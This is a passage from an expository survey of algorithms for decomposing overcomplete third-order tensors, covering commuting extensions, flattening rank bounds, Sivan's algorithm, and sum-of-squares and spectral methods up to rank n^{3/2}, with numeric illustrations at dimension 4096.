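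The eigenvectors are $(1,\pm\sqrt{2/3})$, or about $(1,\pm0.82)$, and neither is one of the three directions. The algorithm has found a shorter decomposition of the same tensor, because $K$ does not determine three directions in a plane. Step 2 can also fail when the decomposition is unique. The four coordinate vectors in four dimensions together with $(1,1,1,1)$ satisfy Kruskal's condition, but a $4\times4$ matrix has at most four independent eigenvectors. For generic $u$ and $v$, none of the eigenvectors is one of the five directions.

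### Commuting extensions, up to 4n/3

This limit of $r=n$ stood for decades. According to UC Davis' *Recent Advances in Tensor Decomposition*, Haolin Chen and Luis Rademacher made the first progress with an algorithm that handles $r=n+k$ for any constant $k$. Its running time grows like $n^k$. For $n=4096$, exceeding $n$ by one percent requires $k=41$, which makes $n^k$ equal to $2^{492}$.

Koiran gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for generic tensors with $r$ a constant factor above $n$, using an idea that Volker Strassen introduced in 1983 to prove lower bounds on rank. Let $T_1,\dots,T_s$ be slices of the tensor, with $T_1$ invertible, and let $M_k=T_1^{-1}T_k$. If $r=n$, the $M_k$ have the same eigenvectors and therefore commute. If $r>n$, they generally do not commute, but each is the corner of a larger matrix,

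$$Z_k=\begin{pmatrix}M_k&B_k\\C_k&E_k\end{pmatrix},$$

of size $r\times r$, and the $Z_k$ do commute. To see why, write the slices as $T_k=U^\top D_kV$, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ rows and $n$ columns and $D_k$ is diagonal. After multiplying by $T_1^{-1}$ and rescaling, one can assume $U^\top V=I$. Adding $r-n$ suitable columns to each gives square matrices with $U'^\top V'=I$, and then the matrices $Z_k=U'^\top D_kV'$ are all diagonal in the same basis.

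The algorithm computes the $M_k$, finds the missing blocks, and applies simultaneous diagonalization to the $Z_k$, for which the number of components again equals the dimension. It then keeps the first $n$ coordinates of each vector and undoes the multiplication by $T_1^{-1}$.

The limit on $r$ comes from the missing blocks. Comparing the upper left corners of $Z_kZ_l$ and $Z_lZ_k$ gives

$$M_kM_l-M_lM_k=B_lC_k-B_kC_l .$$

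Each $B_k$ has only $r-n$ columns, so the left side has rank at most $2(r-n)$. For three matrices $M_k,M_l,M_m$, the columns of $M_kM_l-M_lM_k$ and $M_kM_m-M_mM_k$ together span at most $3(r-n)$ dimensions. Koiran proves that when these bounds are attained, the extension is computable and unique up to a change of basis in the added coordinates. This is possible only if $3(r-n)\le n$, so $r\le 4n/3$. For $n=4096$ the limit is 5461 components.

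Four slices are enough for this, whereas Kruskal's theorem with four slices reaches only $r=n+1$. Finding the smallest extension that is diagonal in some basis is NP-hard in general, so the generic assumption is necessary here too unless P = NP.

### How a flattening counts components

Another line of work begins with the simpler problem of finding $r$. A flattening turns a tensor $T$ into a matrix $M(T)$. If this map is linear and sends every rank-one tensor to a matrix of rank at most $m$, then it sends a sum of $r$ rank-one tensors to a matrix of rank at most $mr$. When the rank is exactly $mr$, dividing it by $m$ gives $r$. An $s\times s$ matrix has rank at most $s$, so this can work only for $r\le s/m$.

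The simplest flattening stacks the $n$ slices into an $n^2\times n$ matrix. It sends rank-one tensors to rank-one matrices, and its rank cannot exceed $n$. Strassen's flattening does better by arranging three slices as

$$M(T)=\begin{pmatrix}0&T_3&-T_2\\-T_3&0&T_1\\T_2&-T_1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a single term $a\otimes b\otimes c$, the slice $T_i$ is $a_i\,bc^\top$, so $M(T)$ is the $3\times3$ matrix with entries $0,\pm a_1,\pm a_2,\pm a_3$ in the same pattern, with each entry multiplied by $bc^\top$. That $3\times3$ matrix sends $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$ to zero and has rank 2, so each term contributes rank 2 to $M(T)$. Since $M(T)$ has size $3n$, this allows $r$ up to $3n/2$.

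Koszul-Young flattenings extend the pattern to more slices. Take $q=2p+1$ slices. Label the block rows by sets of $p$ slice numbers and the block columns by sets of $p+1$. If a column's set consists of a row's set and one more number $i$, the block is $T_i$ or $-T_i$; otherwise it is zero. A single term again gives a smaller matrix, built from $a$, with each entry multiplied by $bc^\top$. The smaller matrix represents the wedge product with $a$, an operation on products of $p$ vectors in which any product with a repeated vector is zero. In a basis whose first vector is $a$, it sends every set containing $a$ to zero and sends the other sets to independent results. Of the $\binom{2p+1}{p}$ sets, $\binom{2p}{p}$ do not contain $a$, so the limit on $r$ is

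$$\frac{\binom{2p+1}{p}\,n}{\binom{2p}{p}}=\frac{2p+1}{p+1}\,n=\Big(2-\frac1{p+1}\Big)n .$$

The factor 2 arises because, as $p$ grows, the rank that each term contributes approaches half of $\binom{2p+1}{p}$ from above. The rank limit is $3n/2$ for $p=1$ and $5n/3$ for $p=2$, and it approaches $2n$.

The count shows only what is possible, because the contributions of different terms could overlap. Kothari and colleagues proved that they do not overlap for generic components when $r\le 2n(1-2/q)-q$. With nine slices ($q=9$) at $n=4096$, a matrix with 516,096 rows is therefore enough to determine the number of components up to 6362, slightly more than Kruskal's theorem covers.

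To find the components as well, Kothari and colleagues use the column space of $M(T)$. If the rank of $M(T)$ is the sum of the ranks of the matrices for the individual terms, this space contains the column space of each of those matrices. The algorithm keeps only the vectors in this space that are zero outside certain rows. Generically, these vectors form the span of $r$ rank-one matrices $d_j b_j^\top$, where $d_j$ consists of the first $p+1$ coordinates of $a_j$. An existing algorithm finds the rank-one matrices in such a span; as Koiran and Oliveira note, it applies simultaneous diagonalization to a larger tensor. Repeating the procedure with $b$ and $c$ exchanged gives the $c_j$. Matching the shared coordinates of $a_j$ pairs each $b_j$ with its $c_j$, and a linear system gives the rest of $a_j$.

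For any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, this algorithm handles $r\le(2-\varepsilon)n$ in polynomial time once $n$ is large enough, but the cost grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. At realistic sizes the theorem gives much less. Its condition for $n\times n\times n$ tensors is

$$r\le 2n\Big(1-\frac4q\Big)-\frac{q^3}{4},\qquad q\ge18 .$$

For $n=4096$ the best choice is $q=18$, which gives a bound of 4913. That is below Koiran's 5461, and the flattening already has about 199 million rows. The bound passes $3n/2$ only when $n$ is above roughly 19,400. The condition is only sufficient, so the algorithm may well succeed beyond it, but no guarantee comes near 8192 components for $n=4096$.

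The genericity theorems of Koiran and of Kothari and colleagues both assume that the lists of $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ are chosen separately. In an activation tensor the three lists are the same, and Kothari and colleagues describe the extension to symmetric tensors as an open problem.

### Algorithms under Kruskal's condition

Kruskal's condition allows the three lists to be the same, so an algorithm that works whenever the condition holds would apply to $K$. In 2014 Bhaskara, Charikar, Moitra and Vijayaraghavan offered \$100 for a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind, or for a proof that none is likely to exist. The problem was open even when the three Kruskal ranks were $r$, $r-1$ and 3.

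Bhargava and colleagues solved that case and others near it. For a symmetric tensor, the $j$-th diagonal entry of $D_z$ in $K(z)=AD_zA^\top$ is zero when $z$ is perpendicular to $a_j$, so the vectors $z$ that minimize the rank of $K(z)$ lie on many of the hyperplanes perpendicular to the components. After a random projection to fewer dimensions, the algorithm searches for these vectors, reconstructs the hyperplanes from them, and then recovers the components. The search takes time $n^{O(k)}$, where $k$ is $2r+2$ minus the sum of the two largest Kruskal ranks. For $r=n+t$ generic directions, $k=2t+2$, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time when $t$ is constant. At $n=4096$ and $r=6143$, however, $k=4096$ and the time bound is $n^{O(4096)}$.

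Sivan's polynomial-time algorithm, which needs only the weaker Lovitz-Petrov condition, avoids this search. It is easiest to follow for a symmetric tensor $K$. Draw a random vector $u=(u_1,u_2,u_3)$ made of three vectors of length $n$, and form

$$\Omega_u=\begin{pmatrix}0&K(u_3)&-K(u_2)\\-K(u_3)&0&K(u_1)\\K(u_2)&-K(u_1)&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is Strassen's three-slice flattening, with random combinations of slices in place of the slices themselves. Term $j$ contributes rank 2 and depends on $u$ only through the three numbers $u_i\cdot a_j$. The condition guarantees that the ranks of these contributions add, so $\Omega_u$ has rank $2r$.

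The algorithm then chooses a random $v$ with $\Omega_uv=0$. Since the contributions are independent, each must send $v$ to zero, so for each $j$ there is a number $\rho_j$ with $v_i\cdot a_j=\rho_j(u_i\cdot a_j)$ for all $i$. The matrix $\Omega_v$ therefore has the same terms as $\Omega_u$, with term $j$ multiplied by $\rho_j$. As in simultaneous diagonalization, multiplying $\Omega_v$ by the inverse of $\Omega_u$ (on the space where $\Omega_u$ is invertible) gives a matrix with eigenvalues $\rho_j$. Each eigenvalue has a two-dimensional eigenspace, and projecting onto it isolates one term, from which we can recover $a_j$.

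The vector $u$ always satisfies $\Omega_uu=0$, but choosing $v=u$ would make every $\rho_j$ equal to 1, so the method needs at least two independent solutions. There are $3n-2r$ independent solutions, and for generic directions the requirement $3n-2r\ge2$ is Kruskal's inequality.

Sivan's algorithm is more general than the generic algorithms but reaches no higher rank, since it shares the three-slice flattening's ceiling of $3n/2$. It applies to symmetric tensors and to arrangements in which some directions are dependent, provided they meet the condition. Checking the condition on the output then certifies that the decomposition is unique. For $n=4096$, the algorithm covers up to 6143 feature directions, and its eigenvalue problem has size at most 12,286, which ordinary linear algebra software can handle.

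### Limits on rank additivity

Kothari and colleagues also investigated whether a better flattening could get past $2n$. Their results concern a property called rank additivity. A linear flattening $M$ has it at $r$ if, for generic components,

$$\operatorname{rank} M\Big(\sum_{j=1}^r a_j\otimes b_j\otimes c_j\Big)=r\cdot\operatorname{rank} M(a_1\otimes b_1\otimes c_1).$$

Their algorithm uses this property both to count the components and to ensure that the column space contains every term's columns. They proved that the property fails for $r>2n$ in any linear flattening that, like the Koszul-Young ones, transforms $a$ and leaves $bc^\top$ unchanged. For arbitrary linear flattenings, they proved this only for $r>6n+2$, so the constant multiplying $n$ in the rank limit could still be anywhere between 2 and 6.

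Lovitz (2026), in *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier*, closed that gap with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which Lovitz used to obtain the proofs. If a linear flattening has an $s\times s$ output of full rank for some tensor and sends rank-one tensors to matrices of rank at most $m$, then

$$\frac sm\le\frac{2n^2}{n+1}=2n-2+\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

The proof averages over random rank-one tensors of unit length. After a suitable change of basis in the output, the squares of the resulting matrix's singular values sum to $s/n^3$ on average, and the fourth powers of the singular values sum to at most $2s/(n^4(n+1))$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a matrix of rank $m$ cannot have a large sum of squares and a very small sum of fourth powers, which gives the bound. Koszul-Young flattenings attain it when $n$ is odd. For $n=4096$, no linear flattening can be additive beyond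 $r=8190$.

A flattening need not be linear. Its entries could be polynomials of degree $d$ in the entries of $T$, and degree 2 looks promising on paper. Substituting a sum of $r$ terms into a quadratic expression gives about $r^2/2$ cross terms, one for each pair of components. If a flattening had about $n^3$ rows and each pair contributed a bounded amount of rank, additivity over pairs could hold up to $r$ of order $n^{3/2}$. Kothari and colleagues proved that it cannot. For a degree-$d$ flattening, consider the part that involves $d$ different components at a time. If its rank is $\binom rd$ times the rank contributed by a single group of $d$ components, then

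$$r\le 64\,d^2\,n .$$

For any fixed $d$ this is linear in $n$, but the constant is large. At $n=4096$ we have $\sqrt n=64$, so the bound equals $d^2n^{3/2}$ and excludes nothing below $n^{3/2}$. The theorem concerns growth with $n$ and is weak at the width of an actual layer.

Doležálek and Michałek (2026), in *Nonlinear methods for tensors*, found a different advantage of nonlinear flattenings. Known linear flattenings cannot distinguish tensors of low border rank from the cactus variety, a larger family that contains every $n\times n\times n$ tensor even when the rank parameter is only linear in $n$. For $n\ge14$, their quadratic flattening separates the two families at rank $n$. This removes one obstacle at that rank, but the bound for fixed degree $d$ still applies to these flattenings.

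None of these theorems rules out a fast algorithm beyond $2n$. The rank of some flattening might reflect $r$ non-additively, and an algorithm need not use flattenings at all. Kothari and colleagues observe that commuting extensions also seem to break down at $r=2n$, which is some evidence for a limit there from outside these theorems. Wein suspects that $2n$ may be a limit for all fast algorithms on generic tensors, but allows that a completely different strategy could exist.

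### Exact arithmetic and estimated moments

Like the uniqueness theorems for generic components, these algorithms assume an exact tensor. Koiran counts an eigenvalue computation as one exact operation, as do Kothari and colleagues. Bhargava and colleagues assume exact real arithmetic, and Sivan also allows exact root finding. For components with rational coordinates, the algorithms of Koiran, Bhargava and colleagues, and Kothari and colleagues also run on ordinary computers, using finitely many digits. This does not help with activations, because a tensor estimated from them usually has no exact decomposition into $r$ terms.

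Simultaneous diagonalization shows how errors grow. Take two directions that are close together, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, with weights 1. The entries of $K$ are $K_{111}=2$, $K_{112}=0.1$, $K_{122}=0.01$ and $K_{222}=0.001$. Suppose the estimate of $K_{222}$ is too large by 0.001 and the other entries are exact. This is about the error one would expect from a million samples if the averaged products have variance near 1. Then

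$$S_2S_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-0.01&0.3\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvectors are about $(1,0.04)$ and $(1,0.26)$ instead of $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$. The inverse of $S_1$ has an entry of 200, which multiplies the error.

An error larger than the gap between two eigenvalues can mix their eigenvectors, even when the directions are far apart. With 4096 random directions, the ratios $(v\cdot a_j)/(u\cdot a_j)$ behave roughly like independent draws, and the closest of the 8.4 million pairs would differ by something like $10^{-7}$. A theorem that the eigenvalues are distinct with probability one gives no lower bound on the gaps. For $r\le n$, however, versions of simultaneous diagonalization provably tolerate noise that is polynomially small in $n$, including when badly placed directions receive a small random perturbation.

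Above rank $n$, the algorithms also depend on exact matrix ranks, which noise changes. With $r=5000$ directions in 4096 dimensions, Sivan's matrix $\Omega_u$ has rank 10,000, and there are 2288 independent choices of $v$. A generic error in $K$, however small, raises the rank to 12,286 and leaves only two independent choices. With estimated moments, one would have to decide which small singular values to treat as zero, which requires a clear gap between them and the rest. The flattenings used to count components have the same problem.

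Koiran, like Kothari and colleagues, leaves finite-precision analysis to future work. According to Kothari and colleagues, a noise analysis of the flattening algorithm would seem to need a noise-tolerant way to find rank-one matrices in a subspace. So far, a noise-tolerant method exists only for the related problem of showing that a subspace contains no rank-one matrix.

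## Sum-of-squares and spectral algorithms for random components, up to rank n^{3/2}

The algebraic algorithms work for almost every choice of components, but they only handle ranks below $2n$ and need an exact tensor. If the components are random, another family of algorithms works up to rank about $n^{3/2}$ and tolerates some noise. These algorithms treat the components as the highest points of a function on the unit sphere and search for them.

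### Components as maxima of a cubic form

Let $a_1,\dots,a_r$ be independent random unit vectors, and let $T=\sum_j a_j^{\otimes3}$, with every weight equal to 1. The tensor defines a function of a vector $x$, its cubic form:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,k,l}T_{ikl}\,x_ix_kx_l=\sum_{j=1}^r (a_j\cdot x)^3 .$$

The first expression needs only the entries of $T$, so we can evaluate $f$ without knowing the components.

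If $r=n$ and the components are perpendicular, the squares $(a_j\cdot x)^2$ add up to 1 for every unit vector $x$. The sum of cubes $f(x)$ is then at most the largest $a_j\cdot x$, so $f(x)\le1$, and $f(x)$ equals 1 only at the components.

For random components with $r>n$ this remains approximately true. At $x=a_1$, the term $j=1$ contributes exactly 1. The other terms are cubes of size about $n^{-3/2}$ with random signs, so their sum is of order $\sqrt r/n^{3/2}$, which is below 0.01 for $n=4096$ and $r=262{,}144$. *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms* (Ge and Ma, 2015) proves that when $r$ is below $n^{3/2}$ by enough logarithmic factors, $f$ exceeds 1 by at most a negligible amount on the unit sphere, and $f(x)$ is close to 1 only if $x$ is close to a component.

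The maxima probably stay near the components for much larger $r$. At a fixed $x$ far from all components, $f(x)$ has size about $\sqrt r/n^{3/2}$. The sphere contains exponentially many (in $n$) well-separated directions, and the largest value over them is roughly $\sqrt n$ times bigger. By this rough estimate, the background reaches 1 only near $r=n^2$, which is also the order at which decompositions stop being unique. The difficulty is finding the maxima quickly, since maximizing a cubic form over the sphere is NP-hard in general.

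### Sum-of-squares certificates

The sum-of-squares method replaces this maximization by a search for proofs. To show that $f(x)\le c$ for every unit vector $x$, it is enough to write $c-f(x)$ as a sum of squares of polynomials, after using $|x|^2=1$ to simplify. For two perpendicular components along the axes,

$$1-x_1^3-x_2^3=\tfrac12x_1^2(1-x_1)^2+\tfrac12x_2^2(1-x_2)^2+x_1^2x_2^2\qquad\text{when }x_1^2+x_2^2=1 .$$

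The right side cannot be negative, so $f\le1$. It is zero only at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the same identity also locates the maxima.

A computer can search for such identities among polynomials of degree at most $d$ by solving a semidefinite program (an optimization problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues) of size $n^{O(d)}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality has a low-degree proof of this kind, because $|u|^2|v|^2-(u\cdot v)^2$ equals the sum of $(u_iv_k-u_kv_i)^2$ over pairs $i<k$. So does the bound $y^\top My\le\|M\|\,|y|^2$, where $\|M\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $M$ stretches a vector.

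The decomposition algorithms use the program's dual form, which produces a pseudo-distribution. This is a list of numbers that stand in for the averages of $x_i$, $x_ix_k$ and so on up to degree $d$, such that the square of every polynomial of degree at most $d/2$ has a nonnegative average. Every real distribution gives such a list, but not every such list comes from a distribution. Any inequality with a sum-of-squares proof of degree $d$ holds for these averages. If a low-degree proof shows that $f$ is near 1 only at the components, then any pseudo-distribution on the sphere under which $f$ averages nearly 1 must have averages like those of a distribution concentrated on the components.

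### The cross-term matrix and the scale $n^{3/2}$

Ge and Ma's certificate starts by writing $f(x)$ as the inner product of $x$ with the vector $\sum_j(a_j\cdot x)^2a_j$. For a unit vector $x$, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

$$f(x)^2\le\Big|\sum_{j}(a_j\cdot x)^2a_j\Big|^2=\sum_{j}(a_j\cdot x)^4+\sum_{i\ne j}(a_i\cdot a_j)(a_i\cdot x)^2(a_j\cdot x)^2 .$$

Squaring turns a cubic expression into one of degree 4, which corresponds to an $n^2\times n^2$ matrix, whereas a cubic form gives only an $n\times n^2$ matrix, whose rank is at most $n$.

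The sum of fourth powers is at most $1+r/n^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. To prove this, Ge and Ma apply Cauchy-Schwarz once more to reduce the problem to sixth powers. The sum of sixth powers is at most the largest eigenvalue of the $r\times r$ matrix of inner products between the arrays $a_i^{\otimes3}$. This matrix has ones on the diagonal and entries $(a_i\cdot a_j)^3$, of size about $n^{-3/2}$, elsewhere. The absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to at most about $r/n^{3/2}$, so the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 by at most that much. This estimate ignores cancellation between positive and negative entries, so it is probably loose.

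The cross terms, with $i\neq j$, are the harder part. They form a quadratic expression in the vector $y=x\otimes x$, and there is more than one matrix that represents it. One candidate is

$$\sum_{i\ne j}(a_i\cdot a_j)\,(a_i\otimes a_i)(a_j\otimes a_j)^\top .$$

If we add the terms with $i=j$, this becomes the product of the $n^2\times n$ flattening of $T$ with its transpose. That product has rank at most $n$ and trace about $r$, so it has an eigenvalue of at least about $r/n$, and removing the $i=j$ terms again changes little. At $r=n^{3/2}$ and $n=4096$, $r/n$ is 64, which is far too large for a useful bound.

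Ge and Ma instead use

$$M=\sum_{i\ne j}(a_i\cdot a_j)\,(a_i\otimes a_j)(a_i\otimes a_j)^\top ,$$

which gives the same value on every vector of the form $x\otimes x$. A direct estimate of its norm multiplies the largest coefficient, about $1/\sqrt n$, by the squared norm of the matrix with columns $a_i\otimes a_j$, which is about $(r/n)^2$. The result is $r^2/n^{5/2}$, which is below 1 only for $r<n^{5/4}$, or 32,768 at $n=4096$.

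That estimate treats all the inner products $a_i\cdot a_j$ as if they had the same sign. To take advantage of the cancellation, Ge and Ma multiply each $a_i$ by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, which doesn't change the distribution of the components. Each term of $M$ then carries the factor $\sigma_i\sigma_j$. A known decoupling theorem allows them to replace $\sigma_j$ by a fresh independent sign $\tau_j$ at the cost of a constant factor. The norm of a sum of matrices with independent random signs is, up to logarithms, the square root of the norm of the sum of their squares. Applying this rule to $\tau$ and then to $\sigma$ gives the bound:

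1. For a fixed $i$, consider $\sum_j\tau_j(a_i\cdot a_j)\,a_ja_j^\top$. Since $(a_i\cdot a_j)^2\approx1/n$ and $\sum_ja_ja_j^\top$ has norm about $r/n$, the squares sum to a matrix of norm about $r/n^2$. The signed sum therefore has norm about $\sqrt r/n$.
2. Summing over $i$ with signs $\sigma_i$, the squares sum to a matrix of norm about $(r/n^2)\cdot(r/n)=r^2/n^3$. Its square root is $r/n^{3/2}$.

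So $\|M\|$ is at most $r/n^{3/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, and with the bound on the fourth powers,

$$f(x)^2\le1+\tilde O\big(r/n^{3/2}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and powers of $\log n$. The proof has degree 12.

A sharper estimate of $M$ could not move the threshold. The squares of the entries of $M$ add up to about $\sum_{i\neq j}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2\approx r^2/n$. This total equals the sum of the squares of the $n^2$ eigenvalues of $M$, so a typical eigenvalue has size about $r/n^{3/2}$. For $n=4096$ this reaches 1 at $r=262{,}144$, and beyond that rank the cross terms are at least as large as the value 1 that marks a component. This limits the certificate based on $M$, but some other method might still find the maxima. Wein's theorem on low-degree polynomials is the main evidence that no fast method does.

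### Extracting components from a pseudo-distribution

A certificate bounds the maximum of $f$ but does not give the components. To find them, Ge and Ma use the semidefinite program to compute a pseudo-distribution on the unit sphere that satisfies $f(x)\ge1-1/\log n$. A rounding step then turns its averages into a vector.

They prove that the averages of $(a_j\cdot x)^{2k}$ sum over $j$ to at least about $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ for a small constant $\varepsilon$, so at least one component contributes at least a $1/r$ fraction of this. Losing the factor $r$ is harmless only if $k$ is at least $(\log r)/\varepsilon$, which makes $1/r$ at least $e^{-\varepsilon k}$. The degree of the pseudo-distribution therefore has to grow with $\log n$.

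The rounding method comes from Boaz Barak, Jonathan Kelner and David Steurer. It reweights the pseudo-distribution by a product of about $\log n$ random linear functions $g\cdot x$. If all the random vectors $g$ happen to lean slightly toward the same component, the product concentrates almost all the weight there, and the reweighted averages reveal its direction. Ge and Ma repeat this until they find a vector $c$ with $f(c)\ge0.99$. They then add the constraint $(c\cdot x)^2\le1/8$ so that the next round cannot return the same component, and continue until they have $r$ vectors, each within distance 0.1 of a different component. A local search can then improve the accuracy.

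The running time is quasi-polynomial, $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is much less than exponential but not practical. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $r=262{,}144$, $k$ must be about 125, and $4096^{125}$ has more than 450 digits.

*Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) reduced this to polynomial time for the same range of $r$. Reweighting needs a high degree because it has to move nearly all the weight to one component. Their algorithm only creates a slight preference for one component, then recovers that component with an eigenvector computation. Koiran and Oliveira point out that this computation is simultaneous diagonalization, which by itself cannot go beyond $r=n$.

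To get around that limit, Ma and colleagues replace each $a_j$ by $a_j\otimes a_j$, a vector with $n^2$ entries. For $n=4096$ these vectors lie in a space of about 8.4 million dimensions, far more than the number of vectors, 262,144. Each vector has inner product $1/\sqrt n$ with the normalized identity matrix, so they all share a small component in that direction. Projecting it away gives nearly perpendicular vectors $v_j$.

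If the sixth-order tensor $\sum_ja_j^{\otimes6}$ were available, one could contract it with a random vector $g$ to get the matrix $\sum_j(g\cdot v_j)\,v_jv_j^\top$. Its eigenvectors are approximately the $v_j$, and its top eigenvector is approximately the $v_j$ with the largest $g\cdot v_j$. Only the third-order tensor is available, so the semidefinite program supplies sixth-order averages consistent with it. Constant-degree proofs, extending those of Ge and Ma, show that these averages are close enough to the true ones when $r$ is below $n^{3/2}$ by logarithmic factors. The scale $n^{3/2}$ comes from having to infer sixth-order information from a third-order tensor.

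The constraints so far allow a pseudo-distribution to place its weight on vectors $a_j+\varepsilon w$, with the same error $w$ each time. The errors would then add up, and the top eigenvector could be $w$ instead of a component. Ma and colleagues therefore add another constraint. Let $v$ be $x\otimes x$ with the shared direction projected away. The matrix of averages of $vv^\top$, which are fourth-order averages of $x$, must have norm at most about one over the number of components still to be found ($1/r$ in the first round). This forces the weight to spread evenly over the components, and they describe it as a substitute for maximizing entropy. A random $g$ then favours one component strongly enough with probability at least one over a polynomial in $n$, so polynomially many attempts are enough. For each candidate, the algorithm solves another semidefinite program to check that a valid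 solution exists nearby, and then excludes that component from later rounds.

The running time is polynomial but far from practical. According to a later paper by Ding and colleagues, it is $(rn)^C$ with $C$ at least 12. With $n=4096$ and $r=262{,}144$, the product $rn$ is $2^{30}$, and $(rn)^{12}$ is about $10^{108}$. Even checking the bound on $f$ with Ge and Ma's degree-12 program would need a matrix with roughly $6.6\times10^{18}$ rows, one for each product of up to six coordinates.

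### Spectral algorithms without semidefinite programs

In the analysis of random tensors, we know in advance which matrix proves the bound. One can build that matrix directly from $T$ and compute eigenvectors, without any search over proofs. Let $T_p$ be the $p$-th slice of $T$, and let $\otimes$ between matrices denote the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left matrix by that entry times the right one. Then

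$$\sum_{p=1}^nT_p\otimes T_p=\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot a_j)\,(a_i\otimes a_j)(a_i\otimes a_j)^\top=\sum_i(a_i\otimes a_i)(a_i\otimes a_i)^\top+M .$$

This is the components' contribution plus the cross-term matrix $M$. Even without $M$, its eigenvectors could be arbitrary mixtures of the vectors $a_i\otimes a_i$, because all the components have the same length and therefore nearly equal eigenvalues.

Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, break the tie with randomness. They choose a random vector $g$, form the matrix $\Phi=\sum_pg_pT_p$, and use it to weight the pairs of slices:

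$$\sum_{p,q}\Phi_{pq}\,T_p\otimes T_q=\sum_{i,j}(a_i^\top\Phi a_j)\,(a_i\otimes a_j)(a_i\otimes a_j)^\top .$$

The term for component $i$ now has weight close to $g\cdot a_i$, which differs between components. After removing the direction that all the $a_i\otimes a_i$ share, the top eigenvector is close to $a_i\otimes a_i$ for the component with the largest weight. Repeating this with independent choices of $g$ finds the other components.

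The random weighting also enlarges the cross terms. Each coefficient $a_i^\top\Phi a_j$ is a sum of $r$ terms of size $1/n$ with random signs, so its size is about $\sqrt r/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for the plain inner products. The norm of the cross terms grows by the same factor $\sqrt{r/n}$, from $r/n^{3/2}$ to $r^{3/2}/n^2$. The new norm is below 1 only for $r<n^{4/3}$, which is 65,536 at $n=4096$. In return, the method is very fast. Reading the tensor takes $n^3$ steps, and the method finds one component in about $n^{3.257}$. Finding all $r$ components takes $r$ times as many, or roughly $4\times10^{16}$ steps at $n=4096$ and $r=65{,}536$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

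Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*, closed the gap between $n^{4/3}$ and $n^{3/2}$. They keep the plain inner products as coefficients, so the cross terms stay at $r/n^{3/2}$, and introduce the randomness at a later stage. They cannot introduce it directly into the fourth-order matrix $\sum_pT_p\otimes T_p$, because contracting it with a random vector leaves a matrix of rank at most $n$, which cannot separate more than $n$ components. So they combine four copies of $T$ into a sixth-order tensor. One copy sits in the centre, and each of its three indices connects to one of the other copies:

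$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(a_i\cdot a_j)(a_i\cdot a_k)(a_i\cdot a_l)\;a_j^{\otimes2}\otimes a_k^{\otimes2}\otimes a_l^{\otimes2}.$$

The terms with $i=j=k=l$ add up to the desired tensor $\sum_ia_i^{\otimes6}$. Ding and colleagues sort the remaining terms by which of the four indices coincide. There are only a few such patterns, and by the random-sign argument each contributes a matrix of norm at most about $r/n^{3/2}$. For example, when $j=k=l$ but $i$ differs, every coefficient is a cube $(a_i\cdot a_j)^3$, and the contribution has norm only about $\sqrt r/n^{3/2}$.

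The algorithm then extracts the components in several steps:

1. Arrange the sixth-order tensor as an $n^3\times n^3$ matrix and keep its $r$ leading eigenvectors, which removes most of the error.
2. Cut down any singular values above 1 in the two ways of arranging the result as an $n^4\times n^2$ matrix. Otherwise a random contraction could amplify the remaining error.
3. Contract with a random $g$, take the top singular vector of the resulting $n^2\times n^2$ matrix, rearrange it as an $n\times n$ matrix, and take the top singular vectors of that. Keep a candidate $b$ only if $f(b)$ is close to 1. About $n^2$ trials find 99% of the components.
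4. Sharpen the candidates by local iteration, subtract them, and repeat on the remaining 1%.

Sharpening has to come before subtraction because the errors of many subtracted components add up. The final vectors lie within about $\sqrt r/n$ of the true ones, up to logarithmic factors. For 262,144 components in 4096 dimensions, $\sqrt r/n$ is 0.125.

The algorithm multiplies vectors by the $n^3\times n^3$ matrix through a short sequence of products of smaller matrices built from $T$, without ever writing out the full matrix. The total time is about $n^{6.043}$, or $7\times10^{21}$ operations at $n=4096$. The largest supercomputers could in principle perform that many operations in a few hours, but the hidden constants are unknown. Memory would also be a serious obstacle, because the $r$ eigenvectors alone, stored in full, contain $1.8\times10^{16}$ numbers.

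| Algorithm | Components $r$, up to logarithms | At $n=4096$ | Time to find all components | Rounding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and Ma | $n^{3/2}$ | 262,144 | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | reweighting by about $\log n$ random linear functions |
| Hopkins and colleagues | $n^{4/3}$ | 65,536 | about $r\,n^{3.257}$ | top eigenvector after randomly weighting pairs of slices |
| Ma and colleagues | $n^{3/2}$ | 262,144 | $(rn)^C$, $C\ge12$ | top eigenvector of contracted sixth-order averages |
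| Ding and colleagues | $n^{3/2}$ | 262,144 | about $n^{6.043}$ | top singular vectors of a contracted sixth-order tensor |

For $n = 4096$, the threshold $n^{3/2}$ is 262,144 components, or 64 per dimension, but the theorems don't cover that rank. They require $r/n^{3/2}$ to be at most one over some power of $\log n$, which the papers mostly leave unspecified. A single factor of $\log n$ reduces the limit to about 31,500 components, or 7.7 per dimension. The algorithms may do better in practice than their proofs guarantee.

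### What the theorems assume about the components

All four algorithms assume independent random components, drawn from a sphere, a Gaussian or the set of sign vectors. The proofs use the fact that the inner products $a_i\cdot a_j$ are at most about $1/\sqrt n$, and that the components spread evenly over the space, so that $\sum_ja_ja_j^\top$ has norm about $r/n$. They also use the random signs of the inner products. Without them, the limit for $M$ would be $n^{5/4}$ instead of $n^{3/2}$.

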